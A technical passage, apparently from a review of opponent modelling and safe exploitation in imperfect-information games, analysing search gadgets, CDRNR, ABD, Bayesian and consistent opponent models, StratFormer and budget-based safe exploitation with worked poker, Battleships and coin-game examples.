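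**The re-solving gadget** gives a loss of 3.5. Chance deals each of the four positions with a weight of 1/2, which is the probability of the coin's colour and leaves out player 2's choice of side. In each position player 2 can stop for a payoff of zero, because player 1's earlier strategy was to quit. Player 2 stops only with the green coin tails up, so player 1 loses (4 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3.5 from the other three positions. This total counts the red coin both heads up and tails up, although a real opponent can place it only one way.

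With **the max-margin gadget**, player 2 chooses a single starting position. It chooses the red coin heads up, so player 1 loses 4/2 = 2. The gadget leaves out what player 2 could win with the green coin. Reach max-margin gives the same loss, because nobody has made an earlier mistake that counts as a gift.

Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one doesn't help. The re-solving gadget then gives 1.75, and the max-margin gadget gives 4.

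These errors change when player 1 plays. Playing is worthwhile when p times the gain of 3 exceeds (1 − p) times the loss, which for the true loss means p above 0.5. With the max-margin gadget, player 1 starts playing at p = 0.4. At p = 0.45, the bound for an exact restricted Nash response allows an exploitability of 3 × 0.45/0.55, or about 2.5, but player 1 risks losing 3. With the re-solving gadget, player 1 waits until p is about 0.54, so it misses a profitable opportunity when p is between 0.5 and 0.54.

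In this game, player 1 could correct for the error by choosing a different p. Milec and colleagues therefore built two more games in which changing p cannot correct for it. In each game, player 1 has five actions, each the best trade-off for some value of p. Whatever the value of p, the max-margin gadget could find only two of the five actions in one game, and the re-solving gadget could find only two in the other.

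### The full gadget

The only construction that Milec and colleagues found to measure the risk correctly is to keep the part of the game that the program has already searched. They call it the full gadget. It contains the first tree, every later subgame on the path to the current one, and the current subgame itself. In the copy with the free opponent:

- Player 1's earlier decisions stay fixed.
- Player 2 can change all its decisions, including those it made before the current subgame.
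- If play leaves the path for a part of the game that the program is not searching, the value function supplies the payoff.

In the coloured-coin game, this means keeping the draw of the coin and player 2's decision about how to place it. Player 2 must then choose one side for each colour, and the calculation gives the true loss of 3. With an exact value function, the full gadget finds everything a perfect opponent could gain by acting differently at any earlier point. Milec and colleagues note in their later paper that it also needs no stored values for the opponent, only a record of player 1's own strategy.

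The drawback is that every search is larger than the last. If each step adds a part of the same size, the tenth search covers ten parts, and the first ten searches cover 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 parts in total, compared with ten for ordinary continual re-solving. After 100 searches, the total is 5,050 parts, compared with 100. The total work grows with the square of the game's depth.

Milec and colleagues consider this acceptable in short games such as poker and Goofspiel, but not in long ones such as Stratego. Nobody has found a constant-size gadget that measures the risk correctly, and they describe finding one as an open problem. In long games, CDRNR could still use one of the standard gadgets. It would then need no more computation than the mixture of CDBR and equilibrium play, but would lose its theoretical guarantees.

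### Guarantees for gain and safety

With the full gadget, Milec and colleagues proved two theorems about CDRNR:

gain against the model ≥ −E

exploitability ≤ gain against the model × p/(1 − p) + E.

Here E is the total allowance for errors:

E = n × ε_R + ε_V × ΣB + (1 − p) × ε_V × ΣO.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of parts of the game that the program searches, and ε_R is the most by which each search can fall short of an exact solution.
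- ε_V is the largest error in the value function.
- B is the number of information sets at the depth limit of each part.
- O is the number of information sets through which play can leave the path that the full gadget keeps. These have a weight of 1 − p because only the free opponent can change its mind and leave the path.

Both sums omit the last part, where the search reaches the end of the game and needs no value function.

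By the gain theorem, CDRNR earns at least the game's value against the model, apart from errors. Like the bound for CDBR, this does not guarantee a profit. The safety theorem has the same form as the bound for an exact restricted Nash response, with E added. Unlike the bound for SES, it holds even if the model does not resemble an equilibrium player.

The error allowance may be too small when p is close to 1. The proof of the safety theorem, like that of the exact bound, compares gain and exploitability in the modified game:

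p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability + E ≥ 0.

Solving this for exploitability gives an error term of E/(1 − p), whereas the published theorem has E. The difference disappears if the values and solutions are exact, but at p = 0.9 the error term would be ten times the published one.

Neither theorem guarantees that CDRNR lies on the gain–exploitability frontier, where every exact restricted Nash response lies. An exact response accounts for the opponent's whole strategy, but CDRNR may give up a large gain beyond the depth limit to collect a small one before it.

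### Risk and profit in small games

Milec and colleagues tested CDRNR in Leduc hold'em against strategies from the first few rounds of CFR, which range from very weak to fairly good. They gave each program the opponent's exact strategy as its model. In most tests they used an exact value function, which they computed by linear programming.

CDRNR's exploitability stayed well below the safety bound. At p = 0.5, the bound allows as much exploitability as gain, but the actual exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. With a suitable p, CDRNR achieved over half of the largest possible gain with almost no exploitability. It also offered a much better trade-off between gain and exploitability than the mixture of CDBR and equilibrium play.

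CDRNR usually gained less than exact restricted Nash responses and was less exploitable. The exception was at p = 0.1 against the weakest strategies, where CDRNR was sometimes more exploitable. In a small version of liar's dice, it matched the exact responses at every value of p.

Milec and colleagues repeated the Leduc test with a less accurate value function, approximated with 500 rounds of CFR. Performance fell only slightly. But against opponents who were already close to optimal, exploitability could exceed the gain, because the possible gain was small and the value function still had errors. Programs for large games must rely on approximate value functions, so this result is a more realistic guide to their safety than the results with exact values.

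Milec and colleagues also compared the gadgets in the two-round rock-paper-scissors game in which SES had gained nothing. The full gadget gave the best trade-off between gain and exploitability, followed by the standard gadgets and then the mixture of CDBR and equilibrium play. All of these methods could reach the maximum gain. The standard gadgets may therefore be useful in practice even though they can misjudge the risk. However, this result comes from a very small game.

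### Local and approximate best response

CDBR needs no protection when it is used to test how exploitable a program is. A researcher who has the program's complete strategy can run CDBR against it, and the program is exploitable by at least the amount CDBR wins. Two earlier methods serve the same purpose.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, the test that DeepStack later passed. Besides tracking the opponent's range, it takes account of the chance that the opponent folds to a bet, and otherwise assumes that both players will check or call until the end. Folding is worth zero. The values of the other actions are

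call: w × pot − (1 − w) × c

bet: f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].

Here c is the amount needed to call, b is the additional bet and f is the probability that the opponent folds to it. The program's chance of winning at the end is w against the opponent's current range and w′ against the hands the opponent would not fold.

If the pot is 10, there is nothing to call and w is 0.4, checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold half the time, and w′ is 0.3, betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5, so the program bets.

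Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than a perfect opponent would. Its average winnings are a lower limit on exploitability, but they can be far below the true figure. The method is greedy and often bets before it has enough information. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the shared cards before betting. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, and 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds.

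Local best response can even lose to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a strategy that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. Limited to those bet sizes, a perfect opponent would win 90 mbb/g against the strategy, but local best response lost 536 mbb/g. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

CDBR generalises local best response, which looks one action ahead and uses a value rule that works only for poker. CDBR can look further ahead and use a value function for any game. In Leduc hold'em, CDBR with a one-action search performed about as well as local best response, and deeper searches generally performed better. Against a strategy from 34 rounds of CFR, local best response could no longer earn more than the game's value. CDBR is guaranteed to earn at least that value if its value function is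 exact.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) introduced approximate best response, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search. It trains a neural network to beat one fixed opponent whose action probabilities it can look up. The method works in many games and can measure a finished program's weaknesses. But it has to train a new network for each opponent, so it cannot respond during a match to a model that keeps changing.

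Milec and colleagues compared this method with CDBR in small games against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. The table shows each method's gain as a share of the gain from an exact best response.

| Game | CDBR, 1 action ahead | CDBR, 3 actions ahead | CDBR, 5 actions ahead | Approximate best response | Best equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 98% | 32.6% |
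| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 77.1% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 45.9% |

With a three-action search, CDBR achieved the full possible gain in every version of Goofspiel, even though three actions are less than a third of the six-card game. In Leduc it came close to approximate best response without training for this opponent. However, a random player is a favourable test because it makes mistakes throughout the game, which gives a search plenty to exploit before the depth limit.

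### Playing against Slumbot

The largest test was in heads-up no-limit hold'em against the abstraction-based program Slumbot. CDBR kept the search small by considering only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. Lisý and Bowling had found that adding these two bets was enough to reveal most of the weaknesses of such programs. Abstractions almost always include them, so the opponent seldom has to translate an unfamiliar bet. The other two methods used the same restricted betting.

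| Method | Winnings against Slumbot (mbb/g, with 95% margins of error) |
|---|---|
| CDBR | 1,774 ± 137 |
| Local best response | 1,388 ± 150 |
| Approximate best response | 1,259 (no margin published) |

CDBR's lead of 386 over local best response is well outside the combined margin of error of about 200. Milec and colleagues argue that the difference between CDBR and approximate best response is significant if the result for approximate best response came from more than 50,000 hands.

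Lisý and Bowling had reported that local best response won much more against Slumbot in 2016, taking 4,020 mbb/g by checking or calling in the first two rounds. That was a different version of the program. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, gave Milec and colleagues the same strategy used in the work on approximate best response. Milec and colleagues ran local best response again on this version and found that checking or calling in the first two rounds no longer helped.

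CDBR won more than twice as much from Slumbot as it would have won if Slumbot had folded every hand. Modicum and ReBeL won far less, although they may have faced different versions of Slumbot. Those programs aimed for an equilibrium and used no information about Slumbot's strategy, whereas CDBR could look up Slumbot's action probabilities in every situation. CDBR also did nothing to limit its losses against a different opponent. Milec and colleagues did not run CDRNR against Slumbot, so the experiment does not show how much of this profit a safer strategy could keep.

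## How can search use mistakes that lie beyond the depth limit?

CDBR and CDRNR follow the opponent model down to the depth limit and assume perfect play after that. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec and colleagues use a tiny game of Battleships to show how much this assumption can hurt performance. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and player 1 fires first. The opponent fires at random, except that it always leaves the top-left square until last. Player 1 can win every game by hiding its ship there, because it needs at most four shots to hit the opponent's ship and takes its fourth shot before the opponent does.

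A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If both players hide and fire at random, player 1 wins five games in eight because it fires first, so the value of the game is 5/8 − 3/8 = 0.25. The table shows the payoff against this opponent for CDBR and for the new method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD), when ABD relies entirely on the model. The second column is the payoff that CDBR's search would calculate if player 1 always hid in the top-left corner.

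| Opponent's moves in the search tree | Expected payoff from the corner | CDBR earns | ABD earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hiding its ship) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 (and its first shot) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 (and its second shot) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (and its third shot) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hiding at random has an expected payoff of 0.25 whatever order the opponent fires in, so CDBR chooses the corner only if it calculates a higher payoff there. With two of the opponent's moves in the tree, the search takes into account that the first shot will miss the corner. But it then assumes an opponent who knows player 1's strategy and fires at the corner next. Player 1 would have two shots to win and would succeed half the time, for an expected payoff of 0. CDBR therefore hides at random. Searching again later doesn't help, because the ship cannot move.

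### Replacing the opponent's options with the model

ABD uses payoff tables at the depth limit instead of a value function. As in other searches with matrix-valued states, each player picks a strategy for the rest of the game from a portfolio. The difference is that where player 2 has to follow the model, the model replaces player 2's portfolio. At each of player 1's decisions, ABD works as follows:

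1. It sets up the two-copy game of the restricted Nash response, in which player 1 does not know whether player 2 is following the model or playing freely.
2. If the game is already under way, it keeps only the part that matters for the current decision. In the model's copy, a chance move deals the hidden positions with the probabilities that follow from the model, chance and player 1's earlier play. In the free copy, the full gadget lets player 2 reconsider its earlier choices.
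3. It cuts both copies off at the depth limit. In the free copy, both players choose from their portfolios. In the model's copy, only player 1 chooses, and player 2 continues with the model, so the payoff table has a single column.
4. It solves the resulting game, usually with CFR, and plays player 1's strategy at the current information set.

Player 1 has to choose the same continuation in both copies, because it cannot tell them apart at the depth limit either.

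In the coin game, suppose player 1 picks first, the search stops after that move, and the modelled player 2 picks heads 80% of the time. CDBR gains nothing at this depth. In ABD's model copy, the position after heads is worth 0.8 and the position after tails is worth 0.4. In the free copy, player 2 can choose between "always heads" and "always tails". The payoffs are therefore the same as for the exact restricted Nash response, and ABD switches to "always heads" at the same point, p = 5/6. ABD also avoids CDBR's error in the version of matching pennies where the modelled opponent pays 10 after two tails. Even in the shallowest search, tails is worth 10/3, because that value includes the opponent's later mistake.

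ABD's version of the full gadget is smaller than the one in CDRNR. CDRNR's poker value functions could evaluate positions only at the end of a betting round, so CDRNR had to keep the whole previous round in its tree. ABD can place a payoff table wherever play first leaves the path to the current position.

### Estimating the model's values by playing games

The payoff tables in the free copy contain only portfolio strategies, so a program can fill them in before it meets the opponent. It may get the values as a by-product of building the portfolios. The values in the model's copy depend on the opponent, so the program has to find them during play.

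Milec and colleagues use sampling to estimate the value of each position at the depth limit for each strategy in player 1's portfolio. The program plays a number of games from the position to the end, with player 1 following the strategy and player 2 following the model, and averages the results. If every game ends in 1 or −1, an average over 100 games has a standard error of at most 0.1. Part of this error cancels out because player 1 chooses an action for a whole information set, and the action's value is an average over many positions.

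The program samples once, at the start of the search, and the payoffs then stay fixed. ABD therefore avoids the repeated network evaluations and compute-intensive training that range-based value functions need. But sampling requires a model that can play the game to the end, including in rare situations that a modeller may never have observed.

### When the model is certain

If p = 1, the free copy disappears and ABD becomes a best-response search. This simplifies the computation in two ways.

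Player 2's strategy is now fixed before and after the depth limit, so the values at the limit no longer depend on what player 1 does. The program can work backwards from the limit, taking the best action wherever player 1 moves and a weighted average wherever player 2 or chance moves. This takes a single pass, whereas CDBR needs many rounds of CFR.

The search can also start from player 1's information set instead of the whole public state, because a fixed opponent's strategy does not depend on what player 1 would do with other cards. An equilibrium search has to include those choices because a perfect opponent takes them into account. Before the first shared cards in hold'em, the search against a fixed opponent has to cover only the 1,225 hands the opponent might hold, instead of about 1.6 million combinations of both players' hands. The saving is smaller for poker programs that already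 avoid listing every combination, but it could determine whether search is possible in games like Stratego or dark chess.

With exact values, this search earns at least as much against the model as any single strategy in player 1's portfolio, because player 1 could always follow that strategy to the depth limit and choose it again there, and each later search could continue the previous one's plan. CDBR instead earns at least the value of the game. ABD can earn less than that if no strategy in its portfolio does well against the model.

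### What the theorem requires

Milec and colleagues state that ABD produces an exact restricted Nash response if both portfolios contain every undominated pure strategy, the values are exact, and each search is solved exactly. Under those conditions it would improve on CDRNR, which can miss the gain–exploitability frontier even with a perfect value function.

No program can meet the condition on portfolios in any but very small games. In Battleships on a five-by-five board with two ships of two squares each, a search that covers only the placement of the ships would need about 10²⁵ strategies in each portfolio, roughly the number of orders in which a player could fire at the 25 squares. This count treats strategies as the same if they differ only in situations that can no longer occur.

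The published proof of the theorem is also incomplete. It first uses a result by Kovařík and colleagues to show that, with complete portfolios, ABD is equivalent to continual re-solving in the two-copy game. It then cites the safety theorem for CDRNR to conclude that the resulting strategy is a restricted Nash response. But that theorem, by Milec and colleagues, only bounds exploitability in terms of p and the gain, which is a weaker result.

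Every restricted Nash response meets this bound, but so do many other strategies, including every equilibrium strategy. In the Battleships game, for example, if player 1 hides in the corner with probability x, where x is at least 1/4, it earns x against the model and 0.5 − x against a perfect opponent. Its gain and its exploitability are then both x − 0.25. When p is above 1/2, player 1 should therefore hide in the corner every time, which raises both to 0.75. CDRNR, searching two moves deep, hides at random. This satisfies the safety theorem at every p, with a gain and an exploitability of zero, but it is not a restricted Nash response when p is above 1/2.

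A direct argument does support the claim for a search from the start of the game. Any strategy is a mixture of pure strategies, as Brown and colleagues point out in their proof for multi-valued states. Players with complete portfolios therefore lose no options at the depth limit, so the search solves the two-copy game itself, and player 1's strategy above the limit is part of an exact restricted Nash response.

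Later searches raise a further problem, because ABD solves a new game at every information set and the solutions may be inconsistent with each other. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with another version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly picks a side, both players see a random signal, red or green, and player 1 then tries to pick the opposite side. The signal doesn't affect the payoffs. Player 1 is playing an equilibrium strategy as long as its probabilities of heads after red and after green average one half. Two such strategies are "heads after red, tails after green" and "tails after red, heads after green".

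Suppose ABD plays this game with p = 0 and complete portfolios. Its search may find the strategy that picks heads after red when the signal is red, and the one that picks heads after green when the signal is green. Player 1 then always picks heads and loses every game to an opponent who also always picks heads, even though both searches are exact. This can happen because ABD's definition doesn't require the two searches to choose the same equilibrium.

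Šustr and colleagues showed that this can happen with a real search method, Online Outcome Sampling, which runs a sampled form of CFR on the whole game but concentrates on the current information set. They chose starting conditions that made the searches likely to disagree. The strategy from each search had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the exploitability of the combined strategy that the program would play was 0.17, even after a million rounds.

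According to Šustr and colleagues, DeepStack and Libratus avoid this problem because safe re-solving in effect follows one equilibrium throughout. Each new search is constrained by the opponent's values from the previous solution, but the full gadget stores no such values. ABD would still be exact if the restricted Nash response were unique, since every search would then find the same one. Otherwise, proving the theorem requires showing that the searches agree.

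### What small portfolios do to safety

Milec and colleagues tested different values of p, again using two-by-two Battleships and searching two moves deep. The portfolio contained four strategies, each avoiding a different square and otherwise firing at random. ABD matched the exact restricted Nash responses, while CDRNR gained nothing at any p.

The match depends on the depth as well as the portfolio. A two-move search includes the free opponent's first shot, so that opponent can fire at the corner immediately. If the search stopped after the ships were hidden, the opponent could only choose among the four portfolio strategies, none of which is certain to fire at the corner first. The search would then calculate a payoff of 0 for always hiding there, although a perfect opponent would hold player 1 to −0.5. As a result, ABD would start hiding in the corner at p = 1/4 instead of 1/2. At p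 = 0.4, the bound for an exact restricted Nash response would allow an exploitability of 0.5, but the actual exploitability would be 0.75. With an incomplete portfolio, p therefore no longer guarantees that bound.

The same weakness appeared in Leduc hold'em, where ABD could not recover an unexploitable strategy when Player 1's portfolio had only two strategies. One always checks or folds, and the other always bets, or calls when it cannot bet. Player 1 could choose between them according to its card, but could not plan to call a bet that it was allowed to raise. The program estimated the model's values from ten games per position.

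Even so, ABD's strategies were closer overall than CDRNR's to the gain–exploitability frontier, both against a random player and against one who makes a predictable mistake in the second betting round. In a shorter account, Milec and colleagues report that against the predictable player, CDRNR did better at very small p because it had an exact value function, while ABD did better above p = 0.2 and came very close to the exact response. A player who wants almost no risk should therefore prefer CDRNR unless a much better portfolio is available for ABD. For larger portfolios, Milec and colleagues point to a method that learns the strategies during training, but they did not test it with ABD.

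### Opponents built to make late mistakes

Most of the evidence for a large advantage comes from four scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em:

- **S1** only checks or folds in the first betting round, and only bets or calls in the second.
- **S2** does the reverse.
- **S3** plays like S1, but folds in the second round when it can only fold or call.
- **S4** plays like S2, with the same kind of change.

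Milec and colleagues also generated 1,000 random strategies as opponents. The table shows the results for CDBR and for ABD with p = 1, including 95% margins of error for the random opponents.

| Opponent | CDBR | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| S2 | 5 | 5 |
| S3 | 1 | 4.2 |
| S4 | 3 | 5 |
| Random strategies | 2.475 ± 0.016 | 2.536 ± 0.015 |

The rules explain the difference against S1. Each player first puts in one chip. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets per round. If player 1 bets in the first round, S1 folds and player 1 wins one chip, which is CDBR's result. If player 1 checks instead, S1 will put in up to eight more chips in the second round, whatever it holds. Player 1 can then raise with a good hand and fold a bad one. This earns an average of 3.6 chips with a king, 2.3 with a queen and 1 with a jack, or 2.3 overall. ABD therefore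 won as much from S1 as any strategy could.

CDBR took the single chip because it assumed that S1 would play the second round perfectly, which made waiting look worthless. The result against S4 fits the same pattern. Player 1 can win three chips by letting S4 bet and then raising, which makes S4 fold. Player 1 can win five by betting first, calling S4's raise, and betting again in the second round, when S4 folds.

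These opponents were designed so that an early profit would draw CDBR away from a larger one later. Against the random strategies, ABD's lead was only 0.061, or about 2.5%, though it is probably real because the margins of error don't overlap. Random players make mistakes in both rounds, and a search that reaches only the early ones can already win most of what is available. How much ABD adds therefore depends less on an opponent's overall weakness than on whether exploiting its late mistakes requires a different early decision.

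### A larger Battleships game

The last experiment used the five-by-five board, with two ships of two by two squares each. The opponent placed its ships at random and again fired at the top-left square last. Player 1's portfolio had three strategies: fire at random, at even squares, or at odd squares. With a search depth of two and 100 sampled games per position, ABD correctly placed a ship in the top-left corner, where the opponent could not sink it until the final shot.

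To find out how many samples the program needs, Milec and colleagues made the opponent less predictable, giving it a 5% chance of firing at the corner earlier. They then ran 100 trials with each sample size.

| Sampled games per position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the correct placement | 83% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

If ships may touch, there are 78 ways to place the two ships, and 12 cover the corner. Random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, so even one game per position provides a lot of information. This is partly because the search compares each placement across all the ways the opponent might have placed its own ships. A perfect score in 100 trials is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

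The experiment shows that ABD can find a distant mistake in a game far too large to solve, but it is an easy test in other respects. The program had the opponent's exact strategy, which contained one large mistake, and exploiting it took one decision at the start of the game. Milec and colleagues do not report how many games ABD won on this board or how exploitable its strategy was, and they did not run CDRNR there for comparison. They also trusted the model completely, so ABD's safety in large games remains untested.

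## Where does the opponent model come from, and what if it is wrong?

In most experiments with CDBR, CDRNR and ABD, researchers gave the program the opponent's exact strategy. In real play, the program has only the hands it has seen so far. It has to use them to estimate what the opponent would do in every situation the search might reach, including many that have never come up.

### Learning a strategy from hands with hidden cards

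In the coin game, player 1 can model player 2 just by counting heads and tails, because player 1 can always work out from the result what player 2 picked. The count commonly starts as if player 1 had already seen two heads and two tails. If eight of the next ten picks are heads, the estimated chance of heads is then 10/14, or 71%. The imaginary picks keep early estimates from being too extreme, and they matter less as real picks accumulate.

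Counting does not work in poker because the players do not show their cards after a fold. Player 1 sees the fold but not the opponent's cards, so cannot tell which information set the fold belongs to. Counting only the hands in which both players show their cards would be misleading, because those are the hands that nobody chose to fold.

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) applied Bayes' rule to complete strategies instead. The program starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might have. After each hand, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that it would have produced the opponent's actions, then rescales the probabilities. If the opponent's cards are visible, that chance is the product of the strategy's probabilities for each action with those cards. If a fold leaves them hidden, the program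 adds up the products for all the cards the opponent might have held.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 bets with the king. Player 2 is equally likely to hold the queen or the jack. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to be stubborn, folding the queen 20% of the time, or timid, folding it 80% of the time. Both types always fold the jack.

- If player 2 folds, the chance of this is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 under the stubborn strategy and (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 under the timid one. The probability of the timid strategy rises from 50% to 60%.
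- If player 2 calls and shows the queen, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1. The probability of the stubborn strategy rises from 50% to 80%.

A fold is therefore evidence too, but weaker evidence than a hand that ends with the cards on the table.

Southey and colleagues tried three ways for Player 1 to choose a reply to this distribution of possible strategies. The first maximises expected winnings over the whole distribution, which is the same as playing a best response to the opponent's average strategy. The second responds to the most probable strategy. The third draws a strategy at random according to the probabilities and responds to that. Since no program can keep track of every possible strategy, they drew 1,000 from the prior before each match and updated the probabilities of only those.

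In 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, all three replies won more than an equilibrium strategy against opponents drawn from the same prior. They also did better than Vexbot, an earlier program that relied on observed frequencies without a prior. Vexbot could wrongly estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then keep folding, so the opponent never revealed the cards that would have corrected the estimate. But Southey and colleagues acknowledge that opponents drawn from the program's own prior are the easiest test for a Bayesian method.

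Texas hold'em is so large that the same information set almost never comes up twice in a match, so observations of the opponent help only if the prior links similar situations. Southey and colleagues used a prior, designed by an expert, in which ten numbers describe a whole strategy, such as how strong a hand the opponent needs to raise and how often it bluffs. Over 200 hands, the resulting program did about as well as Vexbot, with a slight advantage late in the match.

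### Why more data may not correct the model

Tracking a fixed sample of strategies can lead to the wrong response, however much data there is, if the sample leaves out the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose player 2 picks heads 65% of the time in the coin game, and the sample contains only two strategies, which pick heads 40% and 80% of the time. The 80% strategy fits the evidence better, so its probability approaches 100% as the games accumulate. Player 1 then always picks heads and earns an average of 0.65 per game, less than the 2/3 that the equilibrium strategy would earn. The best response is to always pick tails, which earns 0.7.

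Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy when that strategy never changes. He showed that the sampled method can be inconsistent even when the true strategy is an average of the sampled ones, because the probability usually concentrates on a single sample.

His own method searches all strategies for the most probable one. It describes the opponent by the probability yᵣ of each sequence r of the opponent's own actions, such as "check with the queen, then call". The probability of an observed hand is then a weighted sum of these numbers, even if the cards stayed hidden. The program maximises

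Σ (αᵣ − 1) log yᵣ + Σ over hands of log(Σ qᵣ yᵣ).

The first part comes from the prior, whose parameters αᵣ must be at least 1. In the second part, the inner sum covers the sequences consistent with what player 1 saw, and qᵣ is each sequence's relative chance of arising from the deal. The logarithm of a weighted sum is concave, so any local maximum of this function is also the global maximum, and a standard hill-climbing method can find it.

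Consistency also depends on how player 1 plays. Player 1 must keep using a set of strategies whose combined results can tell any two opponent strategies apart, and the share of hands played with them must not shrink to zero. Always playing a best response to the current model does not ensure this. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player 1 who never bets will never learn how player 2 responds to bets.

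Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end it was winning $0.573 per hand, compared with $0.576 for an exact best response and $0.173 for the most profitable equilibrium strategy. The three sampled methods, which used only ten strategies each, won between $0.537 and $0.557. The consistent method therefore won at most a few cents more per hand than the sampled ones, in a game with six information sets per player and against opponents drawn from the program's own prior.

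### A network that adapts during the match

Another approach is to train one network to recognise an opponent's habits and respond to them. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) does this for Leduc hold'em with a transformer that reads the match history. At every decision by either player, its input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation.

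Training has two phases. In the first, the program plays an equilibrium strategy and the network learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, the network learns to play, using a blend of the equilibrium strategy and a best response to the current opponent as its target. The weight on the equilibrium strategy is

0.35 × (1 − e/0.40), or zero if that is negative,

where e is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. The network therefore learns to play a full best response against anyone exploitable for at least 0.40.

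Caen and colleagues tested it against 12 opponents that were not used in its training. The table compares some of its results, in big blinds per hand, with those of an equilibrium strategy that was dealt the same cards.

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | 0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | 0.193 |
| Calls far too often | 0.53 | 0.013 |
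| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | −0.050 |

The average gain was 0.106, but almost two thirds of the total came from the opponent who raises far too often. Without that opponent, the average is 0.041. Caen and colleagues suspect that the network bluffs too much against players who rarely fold. If so, the network had a usable description of the opponent but responded to it badly.

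Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as an equilibrium strategy because it loses only 0.050 to an equilibrium player. That is weak evidence, because an equilibrium player does not try to punish mistakes. In the coin game, "always heads" loses nothing against the equilibrium strategy, yet its exploitability is the highest possible. They neither measured StratFormer's exploitability nor proved a limit on it.

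### Baiting the model

These methods all assume, at least in their theory, that the opponent's strategy stays the same. An opponent who knows that player 1 is adapting can play badly until player 1 responds, and then punish the response.

In the coin game, player 1 earns 2/3 whatever player 2 does, as long as player 1 plays the equilibrium strategy. Player 2 can therefore bait player 1 by picking heads a hundred times in a row without doing any worse. Once player 1 switches to "always heads", player 2 switches to tails, and player 1 earns nothing until it notices. A more accurate model of the first hundred games would not have helped, since player 2 really was picking heads every time.

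*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) includes tests against a baiting opponent, which acts at random for 100 hands and then plays a best response for the next 900. Ge and colleagues also cite deceptive opponents as a reason for adaptation safety. This guarantee holds however wrong the model is, but it allows no strategy riskier than the blueprint.

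### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that a program can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, which disproved a conjecture from their own earlier paper. Some mistakes cost the opponent money even against an equilibrium strategy. Player 1 can treat these losses as gifts and risk up to that amount on exploiting the opponent.

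Player 1 keeps a budget k, which starts at zero. In each game it plays the strategy that earns the most against the model among those with an exploitability of at most k. Afterwards it updates the budget:

new k = k + u − v,

where v is the value of the game and u is what player 1's strategy earns on average against the action the opponent took. Because u is an average, a lucky win does not add to the budget.

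For example, suppose player 2 has a third option in the coin game, which is to concede one point whatever player 1 picks. A sensible player 2 never concedes, so the value is still 2/3. Now suppose player 2 does concede twice, and the model predicts heads whenever player 2 does not concede.

| Game | Budget before | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's action | Player 1's average payoff | Budget after |
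|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Heads 2/3 | Concedes | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Heads 5/6 | Concedes | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | Always heads | Tails | 0 | 0 |

In the third game player 2 carries out the trap by not picking heads, so player 1 earns nothing. The budget falls to zero, and player 1 has to return to the equilibrium strategy. Over the three games player 1 has still earned 2 on average, exactly three times the value of the game. If player 2 had picked heads in the third game, player 1 would have earned 1 and the budget would have grown to 1.

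This always works because a strategy with exploitability of at most k earns at least v − k, so the budget can never fall below zero. After T games, the budget equals player 1's total expected winnings minus Tv, so those winnings are at least Tv.

In poker, a hand reveals only one line of the opponent's play. When player 1 calculates u, it therefore assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly everywhere else, and counts only the mistakes it has seen. In the versions that Jeary and Turrini describe, player 1 must also see the opponent's cards after every hand.

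The method works only in games where gifts exist, meaning that the opponent can play a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of player 1's. The ordinary coin game and rock-paper-scissors have no gifts, and so allow no safe exploitation in this sense, because all of player 2's choices do equally well against the equilibrium mixture. Poker does have gifts, and the money that Cepheus won from older programs without adapting to them consisted of these.

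McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule can exploit opponents even in games without gifts, because it adds a small free allowance to the budget after each game, such as 1/t after game t. The allowance per game shrinks towards zero, so the average loss does too. But the total allowance keeps growing, to about 7.5 units after 1,000 games, so the rule is strictly safe only in a match that never ends.

### Starting from an imperfect strategy

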